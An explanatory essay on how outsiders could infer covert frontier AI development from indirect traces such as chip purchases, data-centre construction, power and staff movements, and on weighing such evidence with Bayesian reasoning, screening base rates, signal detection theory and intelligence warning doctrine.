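# Detecting Covert Dangerous AI Development from Indirect Indicators

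## What a covert AI project is and what traces it leaves

A covert AI project is AI development whose existence, scale or capability the developer conceals from those who would want to know. The main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names two dangers that cross borders: advanced systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to get, and people could lose control of the systems. A government that fears either danger has reason to find out what others are building, but developers who expect objections have a motive to conceal their work.

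Outsiders seldom see a covert AI project directly. They have to infer it from signs such as a building, a power line, an order for chips, or a scientist who has stopped publishing. They can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is concluding that a covert project exists when it does not, which may push a rival to race against a project that isn't there. A *miss* is failing to conclude that one exists when it does, which lets a dangerous system develop unmonitored. Observers who become quicker to suspect a project without better evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms.

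### Existence, scale and capability

The hardest thing for a developer to hide is that a project exists at all. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the example of a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, run by a state that is good at security and has data centres nobody else knows about.

Scale is easier to hide, because people may know of a developer without knowing how much computing capacity it has. That capacity is usually measured in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The research group Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million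 of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch often estimates capacity from electrical power or spending. OpenAI did disclose that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates from this figure that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e. The best guess for Google DeepMind is slightly under half of Google's total capacity. It is normal for companies to keep such figures private, so an unpublished number is poor grounds for suspicion on its own.

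A developer can hide how capable its AI is even when outsiders know which building it uses and how many chips are inside. It can train a model, keep it inside the company or ministry, and release a weaker one or none. Anyone who tests only public products will miss the hidden model, as Baker and colleagues point out, and a dishonest developer might also recognise the tester and arrange false results. Using a strong model in the outside world may reveal it, since the economic or military effects can be hard to overlook. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), two of the most important uses, cyber operations and the development of further AI, may be difficult to detect.

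### States, firms and underground groups

A state has the most resources for hiding an AI project. It can pay for a large site, put it on closed military land, and threaten to imprison employees who leak. But foreign intelligence services, the most capable observers, already watch states for other reasons, and a large project needs many people who could leak.

A firm usually cannot hide its existence, because it has investors, landlords, suppliers, and staff who leave for competitors. It can, however, hide how large a particular effort is or how good an unreleased model has become. Scher describes the established developers as generally law-abiding and very competent at AI. Their competence matters because a company that already runs a lawful frontier laboratory can use the same people and machines for forbidden work without changing how the building looks from outside.

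Underground groups, such as rogue academics or ideologically committed researchers, have little money and leave almost no traces. Scher expects them to progress slowly if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI. But he cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100e to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. A small group could also start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

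Such a group can do only so much without being noticed. Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to push the frontier has to test at scale, which requires the chips and power that make larger projects detectable. How much this helps detection depends on whether dangerous AI requires frontier research, since a group content to modify a downloaded model may never need a large experiment.

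### What frontier development needs

The list of inputs is short:

- **Chips.** Training a model means performing an enormous number of simple calculations on specialised processors. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC.
- **A data centre.** Thousands of chips have to sit in racks, exchange data quickly and run for months.
- **Electricity and cooling.** Nearly all the power that enters the chips leaves as heat, which fans, chillers or cooling towers must carry away.
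- **Money.** The chips and their servers take the larger share, and the building and its power supply most of the rest.
- **Skilled people.** Scher puts the number of researchers who matter for frontier AI, worldwide, at perhaps tens of thousands.
- **Data.** A model learns from text, computer code, images and other material.
- **Algorithms.** These are the methods that turn data and computing into a capable model.

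Most detection proposals focus on physical inputs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that computing takes up space and power, officials can count it, and few companies supply it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Scher writes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and that research needs relatively few chips, which makes a hidden AI programme look harder to find than past weapons programmes.

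### One project, from funding to finished model

Warning analysts distinguish *indicators* from *indications*. An indicator is something an observer would expect to see if a covert project existed, listed before anyone looks for it. An indication is an actual observation that matches an indicator. For example, "a new substation beside a closed military site" is an indicator, and a photograph of such a substation is an indication. Almost every indication in this field also has an innocent explanation, as the following imaginary project shows.

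Suppose a ministry wants to secretly train a frontier model at a site with 100 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so the ministry would need about $3.8 billion, including some $2.6 billion for servers and networking. If the site had the same ratio of computing to power as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, it would hold the equivalent of roughly 90,000 H100 chips, about a twentieth of OpenAI's computing capacity and around half a per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the time.

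A covert AI project's first trace is large payments to hardware suppliers, perhaps through a front company. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that investigators compare them with customs records, though buyers could use shell companies to evade these checks. Innocent purchases can look just as unusual. The Chinese trading firm High-Flyer spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, and according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other companies in China then had so many chips, all of them large technology firms. The founder said he wanted a way to describe the entire financial market. An observer who dismissed the purchase because its stated purpose was financial would not have foreseen that High-Flyer would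 later launch DeepSeek, now one of China's best-known AI developers.

Next, the chips cross a border, which can show up as a jump in imports beyond what the region's known data centres could use. A cloud company that has bought chips ahead of its building schedule will produce the same jump, and months can normally pass between delivery and first use. Sometimes chips seem to vanish after import. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. If smugglers took them, they broke export rules, but smugglers resell to whoever pays, so the chips may now be running routine workloads for many separate buyers.

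Construction is the most visible stage. Satellite images show cleared land, then roofs, then cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Local permits may list each generator. Lawful data centres leave the same traces. Researchers at Epoch AI who were searching a business park in New Albany for part of a Meta site also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site. The ministry may try to hide these features by building underground and pumping waste heat into a lake. That would leave only excavation and pipes to see, and mines and waterworks leave those too.

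The ministry could also rent computing power through an intermediary instead of building a data centre, leaving only a contract and a stream of payments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, since many AI supercomputers serve remote customers. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic. If the two companies had not disclosed the deal, satellite images of the site's roofs and fans would not have revealed it.

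A covert project also needs staff. Researchers who work in public already treat hiring as evidence, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A secret project would not advertise, so the signs would be several specialists leaving their jobs within a few months, giving vague accounts of what they are doing, and publishing nothing. But people who join a start-up before its launch do the same. This trace may also fade as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher argues that once they can do nearly all of it, a project will need computing power but hardly any human experts.

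Collecting data and testing algorithms leave very few traces outside the project. Programs that copy large parts of the web look much like a search engine's crawlers, and small experiments, if anyone notices them, look like a university laboratory's. Researchers do write down their ideas and results, but only an informant, an intruder or an inspector with a warrant will read those notes.

The main training run occupies thousands of chips for months, using a lot of power and producing a lot of heat. Serving a popular chatbot or ranking advertisements does the same. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. A good part of the rest ran recommendation systems, image and audio models, and research in fields such as biology. Finding an unexplained building full of busy AI chips therefore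 does not establish that anyone inside is training a frontier model.

A finished model that stays on the ministry's own computers may leave no trace. If the ministry uses it, outsiders might notice unusually skilled cyberattacks or a sudden run of technical successes, but talented people using a publicly available model could produce either.

Construction and power supply are the easiest stages of a covert project to see from outside, but hundreds of lawful businesses go through them too. The work that would prove what the project is happens on computers and in conversations. Outward traces are still useful, especially in combination. A site that appears in no permit, an unexplained purchase of chips nearby, and the recent disappearance of several specialists from the country's universities are more suspicious together than any one of them is alone. But an observer has to ask how often innocent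 activities would produce the same combination.

*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek or read evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, makes that question easy to skip. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, the analyst Joe Webster argues that a vast military complex in Beijing could conceal a data centre for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. He points to its size, its security, signs of underground construction, and a nearby lake that could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. He acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to such a programme would try to hide it. That is true, but it means that finding no evidence does not count against the theory. A hardened command centre, which Webster thinks the complex probably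 is, would also have guards and tunnels. Listing indicators beforehand, including some that a command centre would *not* show, would have made the theory testable.

### Who watches, and why

Intelligence agencies watch for covert AI projects because a rival's hidden AI could change the balance in military power, espionage and cyberattacks. They have the widest range of methods, from intercepting messages to using human sources, but the least freedom to publish what they find.

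Export-control officials ask the narrower question of whether a chip reached a buyer who isn't allowed to have it. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues offer as a model, checks buyers of American defence equipment before a licence is granted, before shipment and after delivery. A similar system for AI chips could reveal that a shipment had been diverted without revealing how the chips were used.

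Treaty partners would watch one another because a state that restrains itself alone is at a disadvantage. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, and several groups have drafted proposals for verifying such agreements. The main concern in those proposals is undeclared data centres, which their operators have not reported to those entitled to know of them. Domestic regulators mostly know which firms they are dealing with, but must judge whether to believe what those firms tell them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules in several jurisdictions rely on developers to report on their own systems, and says that such reports do not replace outside checks.

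Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists the public, policymakers and investors among the intended readers of its database, which combines satellite images with permits and company statements. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 per cent of the world's working AI capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is presumably lawful but unrecorded because it is in smaller sites or in countries that publish few permits, so a data centre's absence from the best public list is very weak evidence that it is covert.

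## How far an indicator or a silence should change a belief

How far an observation should change a belief depends on two estimates: how often covert projects would produce it, and how often innocent sites would. Dividing the figure for covert projects by the figure for innocent sites gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the observation is if a covert project exists than if it does not. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then takes a short form:

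revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 2 per cent is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Dividing 1 by 50 (1 + 49) turns those odds back into a probability.

The CIA once sponsored tests of this rule on strategic warning, the job of noticing that a foreign power is about to attack. Zlotnick, an analyst who took part, describes the tests in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Once participants had starting odds, they judged only the likelihood ratio for each new report, not whether war was coming, and a computer did the multiplying. If troops were twice as likely to move to a border when war was imminent as when it was not, a report of such a move doubled the odds of war. Zlotnick thought this would help analysts who had already taken a position, since they no longer had to defend it whenever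 a report came in. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on the figures, and the Bayesians answered that analysts disagree just as much, though less openly, when they don't use figures.

### One indicator

All the figures in this example are invented. An observer is assessing a walled industrial site. Two per cent of sites like this one contain a covert AI project, so she starts from that probability, the *base rate*. One of her indicators is a delivery of server-cooling equipment to a buyer with no known business. Such deliveries happen at 80 per cent of covert projects and 5 per cent of innocent sites, so the likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16. If she sees one, the odds of a covert project rise from 1:49 to 16:49, a probability of about 25 per cent.

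Counting sites gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such sites, 20 contain a covert project, and 16 of those receive a delivery. So do 49 of the 980 innocent sites. About a quarter of the 65 sites with a delivery are therefore covert, even though 80 per cent of covert projects receive one. These two percentages are easy to confuse, but for this indicator they would both be 80 per cent only if a fifth of all such sites were covert to begin with.

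Now suppose she heard about the delivery from an informant instead of seeing it herself. Half the time he reports what he saw, and otherwise he claims there was a delivery regardless. He would report a delivery at 90 per cent of covert projects and 52.5 per cent of innocent sites. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 1.7, and the probability of a covert project reaches only 3.4 per cent.

Judging an informant's reliability is hard because people tend to doubt reports that support a theory they find implausible. Zlotnick gives the example of an analyst who distrusts Cuban refugees' accounts of missiles near Havana because he cannot believe that Moscow would do anything so foolish. This analyst counts his prior opinion twice, once in the starting odds and again when he discounts the report.

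### A search that finds nothing

Suppose the observer orders a thermal survey of the site instead. The survey would detect a real project 70 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm at 5 per cent of sites without one. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 95, or about 0.32, and the probability of a project falls from 2 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

Now suppose the developer has buried the machines and piped their heat into a lake, so that the survey would detect the project only 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a clean result becomes 90 divided by 95, which leaves her probability almost unchanged at about 1.9 per cent. A positive result would also be weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 14.

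The relevant detection rate is therefore the one for a developer who is trying to hide, which is harder to estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives estimates for AI facilities of various sizes, assuming nobody is deliberately hiding them. According to the paper, if developers actively concealed their sites, observers could not completely rule out hidden sites of even 100,000 H100e, though a site of that size would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle with data centres that are underwater or have strong operational security.

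Detection rates can also go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race in which the tools that help a state build a bomb unnoticed improve steadily with commercial technology, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. If covert AI development follows the same pattern, a detection rate estimated just after a jump will be too high a few years later.

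A search result also becomes less reliable over time, because a site with no covert project in January may have one by December. Zlotnick makes this point about the Soviet Union's assurances in the summer of 1962 that its military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them had to remember that governments change their minds. In the invented example, if one in a hundred sites without a covert project starts one each year, the probability of a project rises from 0.6 per cent after a clean survey to about 1.6 per cent a year later, without any new evidence.

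### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false in many ordinary cases. If bear tracks in the snow around a cabin would be evidence that a bear has visited, then looking for tracks and finding none is evidence that no bear has. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, applied the saying to Iraq's weapons in 2002, and the astronomer Carl Sagan to intelligent life on other planets.

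Stephens's argument holds only if the observer is not already certain, the evidence she is looking for is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and she takes account of everything else she knows. She must also look, since someone who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. If she shares the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is worthless as evidence. A clean survey is worth almost as little when the developer has cut its detection rate to 10 per cent. If he cut it to 5 per cent, the rate at which the survey raises alarms at innocent sites, a clean result would leave the probability unchanged at 2 per cent.

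Stephens acknowledges that his argument shows only which way a belief should move. People usually argue about how far it should move. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, make a similar point about arguments that textbooks call fallacies, such as "nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they do", which they regard as weak rather than unsound. On this view, the saying is good advice when nobody has searched or the search was poor. It is also correct if it means only that a failed search proves nothing for certain. It is wrong about a thorough search that would probably have succeeded if there were anything to find.

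Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that the probabilistic account does not fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers appeal to the absence of evidence they had little hope of finding. He defends the practice because it leads them to investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a theory to what they should find. This is a good reason to keep working after a failed search, but not to change a belief by much. At the industrial site, the auxiliary hypothesis to investigate is that waste heat would reach the surface, which the observer can do by looking for pipes that run to the lake.

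### Silence that raises suspicion

Some silences are evidence of a covert project. Suppose the scientists connected with the site stop publishing, and that this happens with 90 per cent of covert projects and 30 per cent of innocent ones, because companies protect trade secrets and researchers change jobs. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the probability of a covert project from 2 per cent to about 6 per cent. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov reasoned like this in 1942, when he wrote to Stalin that Western work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals.

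An observer who treats the scientists' silence as evidence of a covert project must also treat continued publication as evidence against one. If the scientists keep publishing, which happens with 10 per cent of covert projects and 70 per cent of innocent ones, the probability should fall to about 0.3 per cent.

An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on rationality, explains that the probability before a test is an average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The thermal survey with the 70 per cent detection rate has a 6.3 per cent chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability to 22 per cent, and a 93.7 per cent chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 0.6 per cent. The weighted average is 2 per cent, the observer's starting figure. If she expects to be more suspicious whatever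 the survey finds, that figure was too low and she should have raised it before the survey.

Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, ignored this in 1942 when he testified that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the "most ominous sign" of all. An act of sabotage would surely have increased his suspicion too, so the lack of sabotage should have reduced it. The Team B panel, which reviewed American estimates of Soviet strategy in 1976, reasoned similarly when it took the failure to find a Soviet submarine-detection system as a sign that one might already exist.

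Webster's argument about the Beijing complex, that a government committed to a secret programme would hide it, is harder to dismiss because some governments would. The observer can account for this by splitting the hypothesis. Suppose half of the observer's 2 per cent belongs to projects that the survey would detect 70 per cent of the time, and half to projects so well hidden that the survey is no more likely to flag them than an innocent site. One clean survey lowers the total to 1.3 per cent. Further clean surveys, if their errors are independent, lower it towards 1 per cent but never below, because a thermal survey cannot distinguish a perfectly hidden project from no project.

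That last 1 per cent comes entirely from what she believed before she looked, and the clean surveys do not support it. To test it, she needs evidence that would remain even if the machines were buried, such as payments or staff movements. Someone might reply that a competent government would hide those too. If he says this about every kind of evidence she proposes, no observation can raise or lower the probability of his theory, even if it is true.

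### Screening thousands of sites

Suppose a government uses an automated system to check 10,000 sites, 5 of which contain covert projects. The system flags 90 per cent of covert projects and only 1 per cent of innocent sites, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, far better than the cooling delivery's 16. The system will flag 4 or 5 of the real projects, along with about 100 innocent sites, so a flagged site has about a 4 per cent chance of containing a covert project.

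American security agencies face the same problem when they give lie-detector tests to their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who take a test more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. Depending on how strictly the examiners read the results, between 95 and 99.5 per cent of the people who fail are innocent. If the examiners are strict enough to catch 80 per cent of the spies, they accuse about 200 innocent people for every spy they catch. When the same test is given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who fail are guilty. The report warns against taking these figures literally because they come from a simple model, but it found that the base rate mattered far more than the accuracy of the test or the strictness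 of the examiners.

Suspects are easier to test because an earlier investigation has already raised the base rate among them. A government can likewise apply a second, independent check to the sites it has already flagged. Suppose this check detects 80 per cent of covert projects and flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. About 5 of the 100 innocent sites will remain flagged, along with 3 or 4 of the real projects, so each remaining site has about a 42 per cent chance of being covert. However, the second check misses a fifth of the projects that the first one found. Officials may also relax about every site that passes, and the National Research Council lists this false sense of security among the drawbacks of screening.

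Nobody knows the base rate of covert AI projects, but we can set rough limits on it. The polygraph report did this for spies. It noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and allowed that the real number could be ten times the number of publicly reported cases. For large AI sites, the supply of chips sets the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that researchers could not trace around a million chips to an owner, enough for about ten sites of 100,000 chips each. The same chips could fill 10,000 sites of 100 chips each, so this limit is too high to help much with small clusters.

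### Indicators with a common source

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of two indicators only if the indicators are independent of each other among covert projects and also among innocent sites. If they are, two indicators with likelihood ratios of 16 each have a combined ratio of 256, which raises a probability of 2 per cent to 84 per cent.

Suppose she has a shipping record of the cooling delivery and then reads about the delivery in a newspaper. If the reporter worked from the same shipping record, the article adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 25 per cent. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, warn that counting the same information twice "would artificially double its impact". She should instead multiply the ratio for the shipping record by the ratio for the article *given that the record exists*.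 Here, that second ratio is 1. If the reporter had also spoken to a driver, it might be 1.5, and the probability would rise to about 33 per cent.

Indicators can also overlap when no source has copied another. Zlotnick describes a large country that threatens a small neighbour with grim warnings, shrill propaganda and military alerts, then moves troops to the border. By then the only believable alternative to an invasion is a campaign of extreme pressure, and a country that wanted to apply pressure would move troops too. The troop movement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, although it would have been alarming without the earlier threats. Similarly, finding a hidden power supply adds little evidence of covert AI development at a guarded site that may be a military command centre, since the builders of a command centre would want one too.

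Zlotnick saw a danger here, because the troop movements would seem very significant to anyone looking back after an invasion. Analysts who can invent a new innocent explanation for each report can explain away all the signs of a real attack. A partial remedy is to ask how common the innocent explanation was before any evidence came in. If one in a thousand such sites is a command centre and one in fifty is a covert AI project, then an AI project is still twenty times as likely as a command centre after seeing evidence that both would produce equally often.

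### The probability at which to act

A probability alone does not determine what to do. *Signal detection theory*, which grew out of wartime work on detecting aircraft by radar, measures separately how well observers can distinguish a signal from background noise and how much evidence they require before raising an alarm. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) recommends it for scoring intelligence analysts' judgements. An alarm counts as a hit or a false alarm, and staying quiet counts as a miss or as correct. Analysts seldom get credit for correctly staying quiet, so the public judges them on a few spectacular errors.

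Swets and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simplified example about the eye disease glaucoma, in which healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so a doctor will make mistakes whatever cutoff she uses for diagnosis. Moving the cutoff to miss fewer cases produces more false alarms, and vice versa. In another example, doctors who order more tests whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5 per cent find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2 per cent finds 95 cancers but alarms 50 healthy women.

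McClelland gives a measure of accuracy that does not depend on where the line is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and a d′ of zero means performance no better than guessing. For the two breast-cancer lines, d′ is about 1.7 and 1.6, so the doctors are almost equally accurate with either. For the thermal survey, concealment reduces d′ from 2.2 to 0.4.

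In experiments, people change how much evidence they require before raising an alarm when the consequences of errors change. McClelland suspects that a well-publicised error has the same effect on organisations. In May 1987, the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf but did not judge it hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, also in the Gulf, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The attack on the Stark gave commanders in the Gulf good reason to fire sooner, but two incidents cannot establish that the first error caused the second.

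The line can instead come from an explicit comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that a covert project exists. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm of acting when there is no project. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented if there is one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

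p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 25 per cent, almost exactly the observer's probability after the cooling delivery. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 5 per cent. The harm from a miss (M) includes only harm that acting would prevent, so a response that is unlikely to work needs a higher probability to justify it.

Each possible response has its own probability threshold, because a false alarm does far more harm with some responses than with others. Ordering another satellite image of an innocent site wastes a little money. If missing a covert project would be a thousand times as bad as wasting that money, the image is worth ordering whenever the probability of such a project is above 0.1 per cent.

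Sabotage is at the other extreme. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating AI. American officials might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a surge towards superintelligence, attack, and provoke retaliation. If they missed a real surge, China might gain lasting dominance. A government that considers only the danger of missing a surge will attack on almost any evidence. If it judges that a needless attack and the resulting war would be as bad as the dominance it fears, an attack is justified only when the probability of a surge exceeds 50 per cent. A delivery of cooling equipment that raises the probability to 25 per cent would then justify an inspection at most.

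## Warning and deception in intelligence theory

Before an observer can estimate how often covert projects produce a given sign, she has to decide which signs to look for. Intelligence services have worked on this problem since the Second World War, mainly to avoid another Pearl Harbor. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes their method in detail. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote it in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. For 25 of her years as an analyst, she worked for the committee that judged whether a hostile power was preparing to attack.

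### Drawing up the list

Analysts build a list of indicators from three kinds of knowledge. Logic and precedent show what any country must do before it attacks, such as supplying and alerting its troops. The opponent's military doctrine shows how that country would make these preparations, and its behaviour in a recent crisis shows what it does in practice. Analysts learn most from crises that ended in war, because if no war follows, nobody can be sure which moves were real preparations. They also break broad items into specific ones, so "mobilisation of manpower" may become a dozen separate steps.

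No covert frontier AI project has been well documented, so observers have to rely on logic and on the habits of lawful developers, though a covert developer may avoid those habits.

Grabo warns readers not to expect much from an indicator list, and writes that ticking off items has never produced a warning. Even a large mobilisation involves only a fraction of the actions on the list, and collectors see only a fraction of those. Preparation times also vary. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May, but the Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt of 1956.

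Analysts spend more of their time watching for change. Grabo's favourite tool is a chronology that lists every oddity under the date it happened, not the date it was reported. Suppose an observer learns in May that a region's chip imports jumped in March. In August she finds a permit for a substation, also dated March, and in December a colleague mentions that three researchers left the local university in March. These reports look unrelated if she files them by date of arrival, but a chronology lists them all under March.

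Critics complained that chronologies make events look connected merely because they happened around the same time. Grabo replies that after a crisis, analysts nearly always found that more of the information had been relevant than they had thought. But she is looking back at real crises, and a chronology of an uneventful year would also contain clusters of events, which hardly anyone goes back to count.

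### Which indicators separate the hypotheses

Grabo judged how much an indicator matters by how rarely it had occurred in peacetime, including in crises that did not lead to war. Countries regularly hold military exercises, but they almost never mobilise the whole nation or release nuclear weapons to field commanders. She was impatient with colleagues who said that all indicators are ambiguous.

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual meant to loosen analysts' fixed mind-sets, includes a technique called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row asking how well that item fits each explanation. She then concentrates on the evidence that counts against one of the explanations. Experiments on whether the technique improves judgement have had mixed results, but it does force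 the analyst to consider the alternatives. Here it is applied to a walled military site, with invented entries:

| Indicator | Covert AI project | Command centre | Ordinary military data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and tunnels | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| New substation | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Hardened communication links to combat units | Unlikely | Expected | Possible |
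| AI chips bought in bulk through a front company | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| AI researchers move nearby and stop publishing | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |

As at the Beijing complex, guards and tunnels do little to distinguish a covert AI project from a command centre. The indicators in the last two rows distinguish the two much better, but satellites cannot detect those indicators.

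Grabo distinguishes true negative indications, where collectors looked properly and the expected event had not happened, from a lack of information. A field report that reads "troop movements, negative" means little until headquarters knows which parts of the country the collector visited. Grabo also estimates that things are normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an analyst who reports every week that nothing unusual is happening will usually be right, even with no information. A long run of correct reassurances is therefore poor evidence that an agency would notice a covert project.

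In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba, and no rumour of the movement reached the West from inside the USSR. American analysts noticed only because the force had to travel by sea. A state that makes its own AI chips can avoid this kind of exposure because its chips never cross a border.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave warning analysts two of their basic terms. A *signal* is a piece of evidence about a particular danger or intention, and *noise* is the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. Before the attack, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, including one that asked the consulate in Honolulu where the warships were in the harbour. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and most of the evidence suggested an attack in South-East Asia,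 which Japan did launch at almost the same time. The Honolulu message looked obvious afterwards because people then knew what to look for. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had enough relevant evidence but far too much irrelevant evidence.

Grabo agrees that analysts have often had plenty of indications and not believed them, as before the Egyptian attack on Israel in 1973. In her account of Berlin in the summer of 1961, however, the evidence suggested that East Germany would stop its citizens from entering the city, but East Germany instead closed the boundary between the city's eastern and western halves. Better sorting of the evidence would not have helped, because there were no signals of that closure to find. Observers who miss a covert AI project might likewise have failed to recognise good evidence or never had any. More satellites or informants would have helped only in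 the second case.

Noise can build up without any plan to deceive. In 1950, before China entered the Korean War, analysts had to sort through contradictory reports, many of which Grabo thinks came from "paper mills", businesses in the Far East that made up intelligence. Rumours about secret AI projects could build up in the same way, without any government planting them.

### Why warning fails, and why good warnings can look false

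Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. In his view, the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive the analysis, less often from analysts, and seldom from the people who collect the information. Every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints a permanent devil's advocate, colleagues soon treat the advocate's objections as a ritual. Betts thought reform could improve intelligence only slightly.

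China's entry into the Korean War fits his view of where failures happen. American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea in late October 1950, and by 15 November an interagency committee had judged that a major intervention was likely. Nobody ordered the advance to stop, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Grabo's rule is that a warning does not exist until the policymaker knows he has received one. She also thinks preparation can make up for a failure of warning. In her example, if the US Navy had routinely dispersed its ships from Pearl Harbor, the fleet would have survived even if every judgement about Japan was wrong.

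McClelland suspects that a well-publicised error leads to overcorrection, and Grabo also describes a case of this. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, some of the officials it had surprised most became the most worried that the Soviet Union would invade Romania. There was almost no sign of a Soviet build-up on the Romanian border, but a senior intelligence official argued for assuming the worst because analysts had not done so with Czechoslovakia.

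A correct warning can look like a false alarm if leaders act on it and the event never happens. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), intelligence services give warning so that leaders can prevent or reduce a threat. In May 1973 Israel raised its readiness after signs that Egypt might attack, and no attack came. Whether Egypt would otherwise have attacked is disputed, but the head of Israeli military intelligence, who had doubted the danger, gained authority from the episode. Similar signs in October alarmed Israeli leaders less than they should have.

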